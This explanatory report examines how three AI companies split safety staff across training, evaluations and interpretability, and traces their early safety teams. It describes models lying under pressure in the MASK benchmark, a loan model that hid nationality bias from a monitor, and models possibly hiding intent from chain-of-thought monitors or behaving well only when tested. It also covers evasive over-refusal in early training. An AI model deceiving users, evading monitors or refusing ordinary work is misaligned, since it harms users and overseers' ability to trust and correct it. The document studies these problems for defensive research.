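# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide their safety staff among training methods, evaluations and interpretability

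## The three kinds of safety work and how staff are counted

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the large language models behind the assistants Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company employs safety staff, people whose main job is to keep outsiders from misusing its models and to keep the models from acting in ways their developers never intended. Some work on training methods, changing how the company trains a model so that it behaves as intended. Others run evaluations, which are tests of what a trained model can do or tends to do. Others work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain, predict or monitor its behaviour.

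How a company divides its safety staff among these jobs is a clue to which approach it expects to work. No company publishes the full division, so outsiders have to infer it. Two good-faith counts of the same company can differ severalfold, mostly because the people counting define "safety" differently.

The three kinds of safety work are easiest to tell apart by how each addresses a single concern, here that a model deceives its users. A false answer alone does not show deception, since models also make mistakes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

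### Changing the training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further using judgements of its answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly rated answers more likely. Raters could discourage deception by marking down the false claims they notice, but a lie they believe would get the same reward as a true answer.

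In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect supervision to get harder as models surpass the people who judge them, and gathering enough human feedback might become too slow and expensive. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, refers to training methods that let weaker supervisors judge stronger models. In one version, an AI system grades answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that the judge will spot a lie more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted model, developers train a stronger model to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats.

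Training can also hide a bad habit. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The training data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model began describing disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch, so it kept the reward. Smith and colleagues suspect this was a reflex instilled by training rather than a plan, though they think only further investigation could tell.

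Work on training methods needs researchers with access to the company's own training runs, raters or AI judges, and enough computing power to train models repeatedly. The resulting model goes straight into the product, which makes the staff hard to classify. RLHF began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more useful, and Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research.

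### Testing for the behaviour

Evaluators test a model for problems without changing it. Capability tests measure what a model could do, such as help with a cyberattack, and propensity tests measure what it tends to do, such as lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for lying built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, two organisations outside the three companies.

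Each MASK case tests a factual proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first pressure the model with a prompt that gives it some reason to misstate the fact. Then they ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. Ren and colleagues use these later replies to determine what the model "believes", meaning only what it answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Another language model reads all the replies and extracts the position taken in each. The case counts as a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, but not if the model dodges or has no consistent belief.

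Among ten models available in early 2025, all now superseded, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Accuracy is scored separately, which matters because models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but to be less honest (−0.60).

Staff are the main expense of an evaluation. MASK has sixteen authors and 1,500 cases. Its pressure prompts were written by hand because prompts from a language model tend to include details, such as a firm called "ABC Company", that reveal the test. The evaluation needs little computing and no training. Each model gives four to six replies per case, or 6,000 to 9,000 in total, which the judge then reads. Managers can act on the resulting score before release. The companies regularly need such scores because their published frontier safety policies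 tie dangerous capability levels to required tests and safeguards.

The meaning of a MASK score is open to dispute. Ren and colleagues avoided openly fictional scenarios and report that models acknowledged their lies when asked. Smith and colleagues, who use a MASK case as an example, think it unclear whether a model in such a scenario is deceiving anyone or just playing the role it was assigned in the prompt. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading a false press statement, but it matters a good deal for the more serious worry about a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, because such a model could earn an excellent score.

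### Looking inside

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If deception leaves a trace in the activations, researchers might find it even in a model whose answers all look honest.

Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. Researchers collect texts with yes-or-no labels and record the activation x at each of a text's n tokens. They then fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that

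score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

comes out high for the "yes" texts and low for the others. From then on, any new text that scores above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a very large set, in the hope that each feature means something to a person. One of them might, with luck, stand for deceit. (Google DeepMind's interpretability team stepped back from SAEs in 2025.)

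A probe for deception depends on examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has good ones yet. A model trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase may be acting by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. Designing better examples is evaluation work, and interpretability researchers can't make progress on these probes until someone does it.

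Interpretability needs specialists with full access to a model's internals. Its computing needs vary widely. A probe takes very little computing power to run, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must be trained on a very large set of recorded activations. The best result of this work is an explanation, but it more often produces a detector. Some of the outside experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticize it for this because "detection is not prevention". That objection is fair when nobody acts on what the detector finds, but Smith and colleagues list ways to act on it. Developers could run the detector during safety tests, keep it running after release, or use it in training to reduce the rate of deception.

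### Why the categories leak

So a single detector built by one team could serve all three kinds of work. This is already close to the case with monitoring, which means watching a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal signals while people use it. Monitoring draws on training, testing and interpretability, so it doesn't belong to just one of them.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that read Gemini's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Using a language model of similar strength instead might double the cost of serving each request. Probes reuse activations Gemini has already computed, and the best ones did as well as the language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers sent a probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model, the combination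 made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Attackers who adapted to the defence still got through at much the same rate. Google has put probes of this kind into the public version of Gemini.

Chughtai and Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the one on deception detectors, and Kramár, Conmy and Nanda have published as part of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. An organisation chart would put such people under interpretability, but they built a product safeguard against misuse. If a count lists monitoring separately, readers can at least see how it classifies this work.

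Scalable oversight can be used for both training and testing. When a judge picks the winner of a debate, developers can use the verdict as a reward to train the model or as a score to test it. The same people can do both kinds of work.

Training staff and monitoring staff also depend on each other through the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If training rewards reasoning for looking clean, a model may learn to hide those signs, so OpenAI advises developers against such rewards. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI acknowledged that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, to a limited extent. It said it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

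### Where staffing figures come from

Companies know their own staff lists, but they also decide which teams to call safety teams, and they have an incentive to appear well staffed. The Future of Life Institute's survey includes this kind of self-reported evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, answered that it had fully implemented its frontier safety policy. Others can hold the company to that dated public claim, but the answer alone doesn't show that the claim is true.

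Zico Kolter, who heads the OpenAI safety panel that Fortune (2025) had profiled, testified when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in spring 2026. He put the company's safety staff at about 200. According to a live update from the courtroom, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he described teams for guardrails and evaluations, the frontier safety policy, alignment training, the written specification of how models should behave, and investigations. The update mentions no interpretability team. Although Kolter was under oath, his total depends on what counts as safety work, and a stricter definition would exclude some of these teams.

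Safety was in dispute at that trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Sam Altman, its chief executive, defended the for-profit structure as the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about safety teams that the company had disbanded. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she conceded under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach was better than that of Musk's xAI. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of a group of safety staff had left. Former employees know who left but are less likely to know who has replaced them.

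Organisation charts show which groups exist on a given date but not what their members work on. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of two dissolved groups, the Superalignment team (for AI much smarter than people) and the AGI Readiness team. A chart would show that both groups were gone but not that some of their research had continued.

Job postings are public, dated and easy to count, but they don't directly measure staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. A team with twenty openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and one listing can lead to ten hires or to none. Research's share of openings can also fall just because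 sales hiring has surged.

Job postings give an especially distorted picture of safety teams. The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* noted that OpenAI had an alignment team with no public vacancies, and that the company's "safety" openings were for traditional security. A team that isn't hiring does not appear in such data. Senior staff are also hard to count this way. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a much-used job board, warns that employers often do not advertise senior roles. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which analyses three years of that board's AI safety listings, identifies information security as a very important skill at AI companies. This suggests that a count of "safety jobs" would include many security engineers.

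Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, giving each paper its single best-fitting category. They found that 39% were about making better use of human feedback, 24% were about interpretability and 11% were about safety evaluations. These shares are an unreliable guide to how staff are divided, because companies have more reason to withhold some kinds of research than others. Research on breaking a model's defences can help attackers, for example, while interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish.

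Counts also depend on how credit for joint papers is divided. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) credited each company with its share of a paper's authors, so a four-author paper with two authors from OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They also defined safety more broadly, to include harms after release, and covered five companies over a longer period, which gave them 383 company papers before weighting by author share. The public database they started with had no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website.

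Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a quicker method. Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that the safety share was falling at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, an omission he could fix. Another reader raised the more basic objection that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so most of the total against which to measure safety is not public.

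Outside estimates combine these sources and have the same faults. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people who make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and calls the underlying figures a "rough estimate". One reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of the whole field, complained that it included all 25 staff of his research centre, though perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. He also did not understand why it listed Google DeepMind alongside such centres but left out Anthropic and OpenAI.

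### An invented company

The figures below are made up. A company has 1,000 employees, and six of its teams have some claim to the word "safety".

| Teams that count as safety | Staff | Share of the company | Interpretability's share of safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods (9), evaluations (6), interpretability (5) | 20 | 2% | 25% |
| The same, plus content moderation (60) | 80 | 8% | 6% |
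| The same, plus security (45) | 125 | 12.5% | 4% |
| The same, plus policy (25) | 150 | 15% | 3% |

The top and bottom rows cover the same staff. A critic who puts the safety share at 2% and a spokesperson who puts it at 15% can both be telling the truth. Interpretability makes up a quarter or a thirtieth of the safety effort, depending on the row. If two of the five interpretability researchers spend the year on a probe for the product and are counted under monitoring, their team's share of the core twenty drops from 25% to 15%.

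As a company grows, a team's share of the safety staff can rise while its share of all employees falls. Suppose that a year later the company employs 2,500 people, and interpretability has doubled to ten while training methods and evaluations still have fifteen between them. Interpretability has risen to 40% of the core safety staff but fallen from 0.5% to 0.4% of the company.

A company's computing budget, publications and stated priorities may each favour a different kind of safety work than its headcount does. In the first year of the example, the nine people on training methods might use most of the core teams' computing power because they keep retraining models, while the interpretability team writes eight of the year's twelve safety papers and the chief executive tells interviewers that evaluations come first. The company would then favour training methods by headcount and computing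 power, interpretability by papers, and evaluations by its own account.

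## The first safety teams, 2016 to mid-2023

DeepMind, then a London laboratory owned by Google, has had an AGI safety team since 2016. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, which opened in late 2015, also employed safety researchers early on. People who had just left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. Staff numbers from these years are scarce, so who wrote which papers, and on what subjects, is better evidence of how each company divided its effort.

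### Learning a goal from comparisons

Safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI both began with the problem of specifying what an AI system should do. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. This works well when the reward is easy to write as a formula, such as the score in a video game. Nobody knows a good formula for cleaning a table, and an agent can collect plenty of reward from a poorly chosen formula without doing what its designers wanted.

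Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the reward from people instead. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. In their method a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

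P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare.

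A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The method was cheap, though. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing.

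The researchers also found that the method broke down when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, because the reward model then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, so the method needs a steady supply of human judges.

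### Circuits, and the split at OpenAI

OpenAI also had a separate interpretability group under Chris Olah. It studied networks that classify images and looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that together do something a person can understand. For example, one unit detected cars by combining signals from earlier units that responded to windows at the top of a shape and wheels at the bottom. This work needed no human raters and had no obvious use in a product.

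Products were becoming important to OpenAI. In 2020 it released the language model GPT-3 and then its first commercial product, an API that let other companies' software send requests to the model. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, who had co-written the 2017 paper, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. It said their new project, which became Anthropic, would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Olah left too, as did Tom Brown, who had also co-written the 2017 paper.

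Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a May 2021 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's announcement mentions no disagreement. Both accounts suggest that commercial work contributed to the split, but two anonymous sources and a friendly announcement are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

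In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would integrate research, product and safety more closely under Mira Murati, whom it praised for leading the API launch. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, left about a month later and went on to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Jan Leike, his co-author from DeepMind, came to OpenAI to lead its alignment team and in 2023 became co-leader of the Superalignment team. The 2017 paper now had authors at all three companies and a nonprofit.

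"A handful" is imprecise and includes people who did not work on safety. The effect on the kinds of work is clearer. OpenAI lost the leader of its interpretability group, but its work on human feedback continued under Leike and soon reached customers.

### From preferences to a product

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word on a web page, not to do what a user asks. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Its answer might include gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a random page.

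*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team retrained GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. The team began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, some sent by customers through the API and some written by the contractors themselves. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

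Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers written by models. Ranking collects judgements efficiently, since an ordering of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model with the same formula as in 2017, but this one scored a whole answer rather than each moment of a clip.

The last step was optimisation. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the scores. A reward model is only an imperfect copy of the people who trained it, so a language model that chases its score too hard may end up writing odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty and optimised

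score − β · log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_old is the probability that the model from the demonstration step would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely must therefore score at least 4.6β higher to be worth it.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did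 no better without that request, and the team found no improvement on bias.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the two main training steps for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. They concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones. They also worried that aligning a model can make it worse at other tasks, a loss they called an "alignment tax", and that developers might not adopt a method if the loss was too large. InstructGPT did at first score lower on several academic tests, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

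In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. That November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way. From then on an alignment team could justify its budget partly by pointing to customer demand, which an interpretability team could not easily do.

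There is a decent case that InstructGPT was mostly product work rather than safety work. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in training, the team put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The case for calling it safety work is that several proposals for controlling AI much smarter than people build on the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and using it in a real product showed what worked. The team also expected that the technique could teach models to refuse some instructions.

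The project also shows that it is hard to judge the size of a team from a paper. Two of the paper's twenty authors had already left for Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. The 40 or so contractors did much of the work but would not appear in any count of OpenAI's safety staff.

### DeepMind's two teams

By 2022 DeepMind had divided its technical AGI safety work between an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team. DeepMind said that, very roughly, the Alignment Team came up with approaches and the Scalable Alignment Team made them work on the strongest models available.

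The Scalable Alignment Team ran a few large projects on language models. Its members expected human judges to miss subtle errors, and they doubted that a model's stated reasons would always be its real ones. They wanted models to criticise each other's answers, as in debate, to help the judges. They also wanted to tie a model's explanations to its actual reasoning, possibly through interpretability, and to attack models to find failures that ordinary use would not reveal. They thought none of these methods would be enough alone. For example, a judge who gets help but can't check a model's explanations may be misled by one that is plausible but doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. The team also studied the judges themselves, so it recruited cognitive scientists as well as machine learning researchers.

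The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once. Some members worked on arguments, for instance about how hard alignment is likely to be. Others ran experiments, building examples of models that learn the wrong goal and studying "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. They were also developing interpretability tools for language models, along similar lines to Anthropic's.

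Members of DeepMind's Alignment Team chose most of their own projects. To start one, a member had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk, and then find enough colleagues to join. The team's priorities had shifted noticeably over the previous year. A breakdown of its staff by method would therefore have reflected members' interests at the time as much as any decision by DeepMind. Interpretability was one of several projects there, whereas Anthropic had a standing interpretability group.

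### Superposition

Olah and some of his colleagues continued this work at Anthropic, moving from image models to small language models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's strategy, reports some early success. The group had found a mechanism that seemed to drive much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. It also names an obstacle, superposition, which Anthropic's researchers had studied in 2022 in networks small enough to analyze completely.

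Many units in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't label each unit with a single meaning. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a direction across many units.

The activations of a layer with only two units can be drawn as a point on a plane. If the network has to represent five features in that layer, it can give them five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow and ignores any reading below, say, 0.4.

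| Reading along each arrow | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 is active | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 are active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is active. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it fails badly, because the next layer misses both and detects feature 2, which isn't there. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Most of what a language model has to represent is probably like this, because any one sentence is about very few things.

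This makes interpretability harder, because both units in the example respond to nearly everything, and looking at them one at a time reveals almost nothing. If one of the five features stood for deceit, an inspector could easily miss it. Researchers instead have to find the arrows, without knowing how many there are or what they mean. Anthropic's interpretability group built its agenda around this problem, and sparse autoencoders were its main attempt to solve it in the following years.

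### Constitutional AI

Meanwhile, other researchers at Anthropic were changing how the company trained its models. Crowdworkers had previously judged which answers were harmful, and they tended to reward evasive ones. The resulting model often refused to discuss anything controversial and could get stuck refusing for the rest of a conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the crowdworkers' judgements of harm with those of an AI system applying a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

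The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer almost anything. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it suggested an app. They then told it to point out what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Finally, they told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking.

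For Anthropic's 2022 paper "Constitutional AI", researchers had a language model criticize and rewrite its own answers to 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. The model revised each answer four times, each time using one of sixteen principles drawn at random. The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate the rewritten answers, mixing in ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful.

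The second stage follows the recipe for InstructGPT, except that a language model, rather than people, compares answers for harmlessness. The newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. Another language model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one. The researchers combined these probabilities with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and optimised against it. They used no human labels on individual answers to judge harmfulness.

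Crowdworkers found the new models almost never evasive and, at a given level of helpfulness, less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours their method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question, while the older model had learned from workers who rewarded evasion. They also found that too much training made the models preachy, with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Many of the critiques were inaccurate, and for large models skipping them made little difference.

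Later developers have adopted the idea, with some reservations. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a loss of helpfulness as a drawback of the method. It also cites Llama 3-8B, a small model that got worse from training on model-written text. As an example of adoption, it gives the Swiss AI Initiative, which aligned its model Apertus with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values.

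Training with a constitution required far fewer human raters. InstructGPT had relied on tens of thousands of human rankings, and a new rule about harm would have meant collecting more. With a constitution, a few researchers with enough computing power could rewrite a sentence and train the model again.

*Constitutional AI* has 51 authors, including Olah and Nelson Elhage, who mainly worked on interpretability. Using this list to estimate the size of Anthropic's training-method group would give a number that is much too high.

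### Anthropic's portfolio

In its March 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic said it wanted several kinds of safety work at once because it did not know how hard safety would turn out to be. It described three scenarios and considered what work would be useful in each. It divided the middle scenario further, since that one covers a wide range of difficulty.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Work it calls for |
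|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient | Training methods; help for policymakers with misuse and shifts of power |
| Intermediate, easier end | Catastrophe is possible, but steady improvement can prevent it | Further work on methods like Constitutional AI |
| Intermediate, harder end | Catastrophe is possible, and better training alone may not prevent it | Interpretability as the best bet |
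| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI much more capable than people | Evidence of the danger, and a warning to the world to stop |

The first and last scenarios may look the same for a long time, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may only be acting safe. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, and this is the main argument for its interpretability group. The company called the work "a big, risky bet" and hoped it would one day allow something like a code review of a model.

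The argument depends on whether interpretability can deliver such a review, and in 2023 there was little evidence that it could. Anthropic pointed to circuits in image models and some progress with small language models, but these results fell far short of finding a hidden plan in a large model. Still, a company that takes the pessimistic scenario seriously has a reason to fund the work even if it is unlikely to succeed, provided the alternatives can't deliver that review.

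Anthropic sorted its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science". Alignment capabilities roughly means training methods. Alignment science covers interpretability and evaluations, because both examine whether a model is really aligned. Whether RLHF counted as safety research was disputed, and Anthropic used this scheme to argue that it did, even though RLHF also made money. Its reasons were that Constitutional AI would have been impossible without RLHF, and that companies may invest more in safety if safer models are also worth more to customers.

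Anthropic's statement lists six areas of current safety work. Two are training methods: scalable oversight, and rewarding a model for sound steps rather than for results. Two others are interpretability and the closely related research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. The last two mainly involve testing, one for dangerous traits such as deception and the other for effects on society. That makes two areas for each kind of work, but the statement gives no staff numbers or budgets for them, and Anthropic expected to move resources quickly as it learned more.

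Much of the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic was still tied to the training work. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT and Constitutional AI were testing models, but mainly to find out whether a training method had worked. To test for dangerous traits, Anthropic planned to deliberately train small models to be deceptive and study them while they were too weak to do harm. It also planned to commit publicly, in the near future, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them.

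## OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 to May 2024

Four months after Anthropic published its strategy statement, OpenAI moved most of its alignment researchers into a new team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI called such systems superintelligence and thought they could arrive within the decade.

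OpenAI also required any solution to come with enough evidence and argument to convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

### One team for all three kinds of work

To align a superintelligence, the team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it help align stronger systems. The plan depended on people being able to trust the first automated researcher, and OpenAI gave three steps for making it trustworthy.

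The first step was to train the automated alignment researcher. AI systems would help people judge other AI systems' work (scalable oversight), and the team would study how a model trained on tasks people can judge behaves on tasks they can't (generalization). The second step was to check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious internal computations (automated interpretability). Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its techniques caught the worst of them (adversarial testing). The plan needed training methods, evaluations and interpretability, and one team was responsible for all three.

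Most of Superalignment's staff came from the alignment team that had produced InstructGPT. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites a tweet in which Leike said that most of that team had joined the new one. Researchers from elsewhere in the company joined too, and OpenAI advertised for machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Other staff continued to work on ChatGPT's safety and on misuse, and later in 2023 OpenAI set up a separate Preparedness team to test for dangerous capabilities.

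OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the team by kind of work, but the team's two main papers offer some evidence. The paper on generalization, credited to the "Superalignment Generalization team", has ten primary authors. The paper on interpretability, credited to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", has four main contributors. Leo Gao and Jeffrey Wu are in both groups, so the papers account for twelve people besides the two leaders. That is perhaps half of the team, which had about 25 members left when it ended. The ten-to-four ratio is weak evidence of how the rest were divided, since some of them presumably worked on scalable oversight or adversarial testing.

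### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is computing power, mainly access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike said at the time that 20% was "not a small amount".

The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. It didn't specify how much the team would get in any one year. In Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a person familiar with the team said nobody ever explained the calculation. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the computing power coming in the fourth year.

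A hypothetical example shows how far apart these readings are. If the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplied 100 units a year, and the company's total supply then doubled annually, OpenAI would use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over four years, or 1,500 in all.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
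| A fifth of everything, growing with the company | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 supply, every year | 20 | 80 | 5% |
| A twentieth of the July 2023 supply, every year | 5 | 20 | 1% |
| The same 20 units, with 14 of them in the last year | 2 | 20 | 1% |

Press reports often suggested the reading in the top row. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which omits the cut-off date. Under the reading in the bottom row, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power during the ten months it existed and still been on schedule.

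### Weak-to-strong generalization

In December 2023, the team published its best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. People would be in that position if they had to decide whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model were safe to run. Since nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, the researchers used a small model in place of the human and a large one, up to GPT-4, in place of the superhuman model.

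They began by training the small model on the correct answers for some task and having it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. To find out how well the large model could have done with a perfect teacher, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers and called this copy's score the strong ceiling. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the large model achieves despite its weak teacher:

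performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

If the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one, the large model has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. If it only matched the small model, it would recover nothing. The measure becomes unreliable when the small model is nearly as good as the ceiling. With scores of 60% and 62%, a single point of noise in the large model's score changes the result by 0.5.

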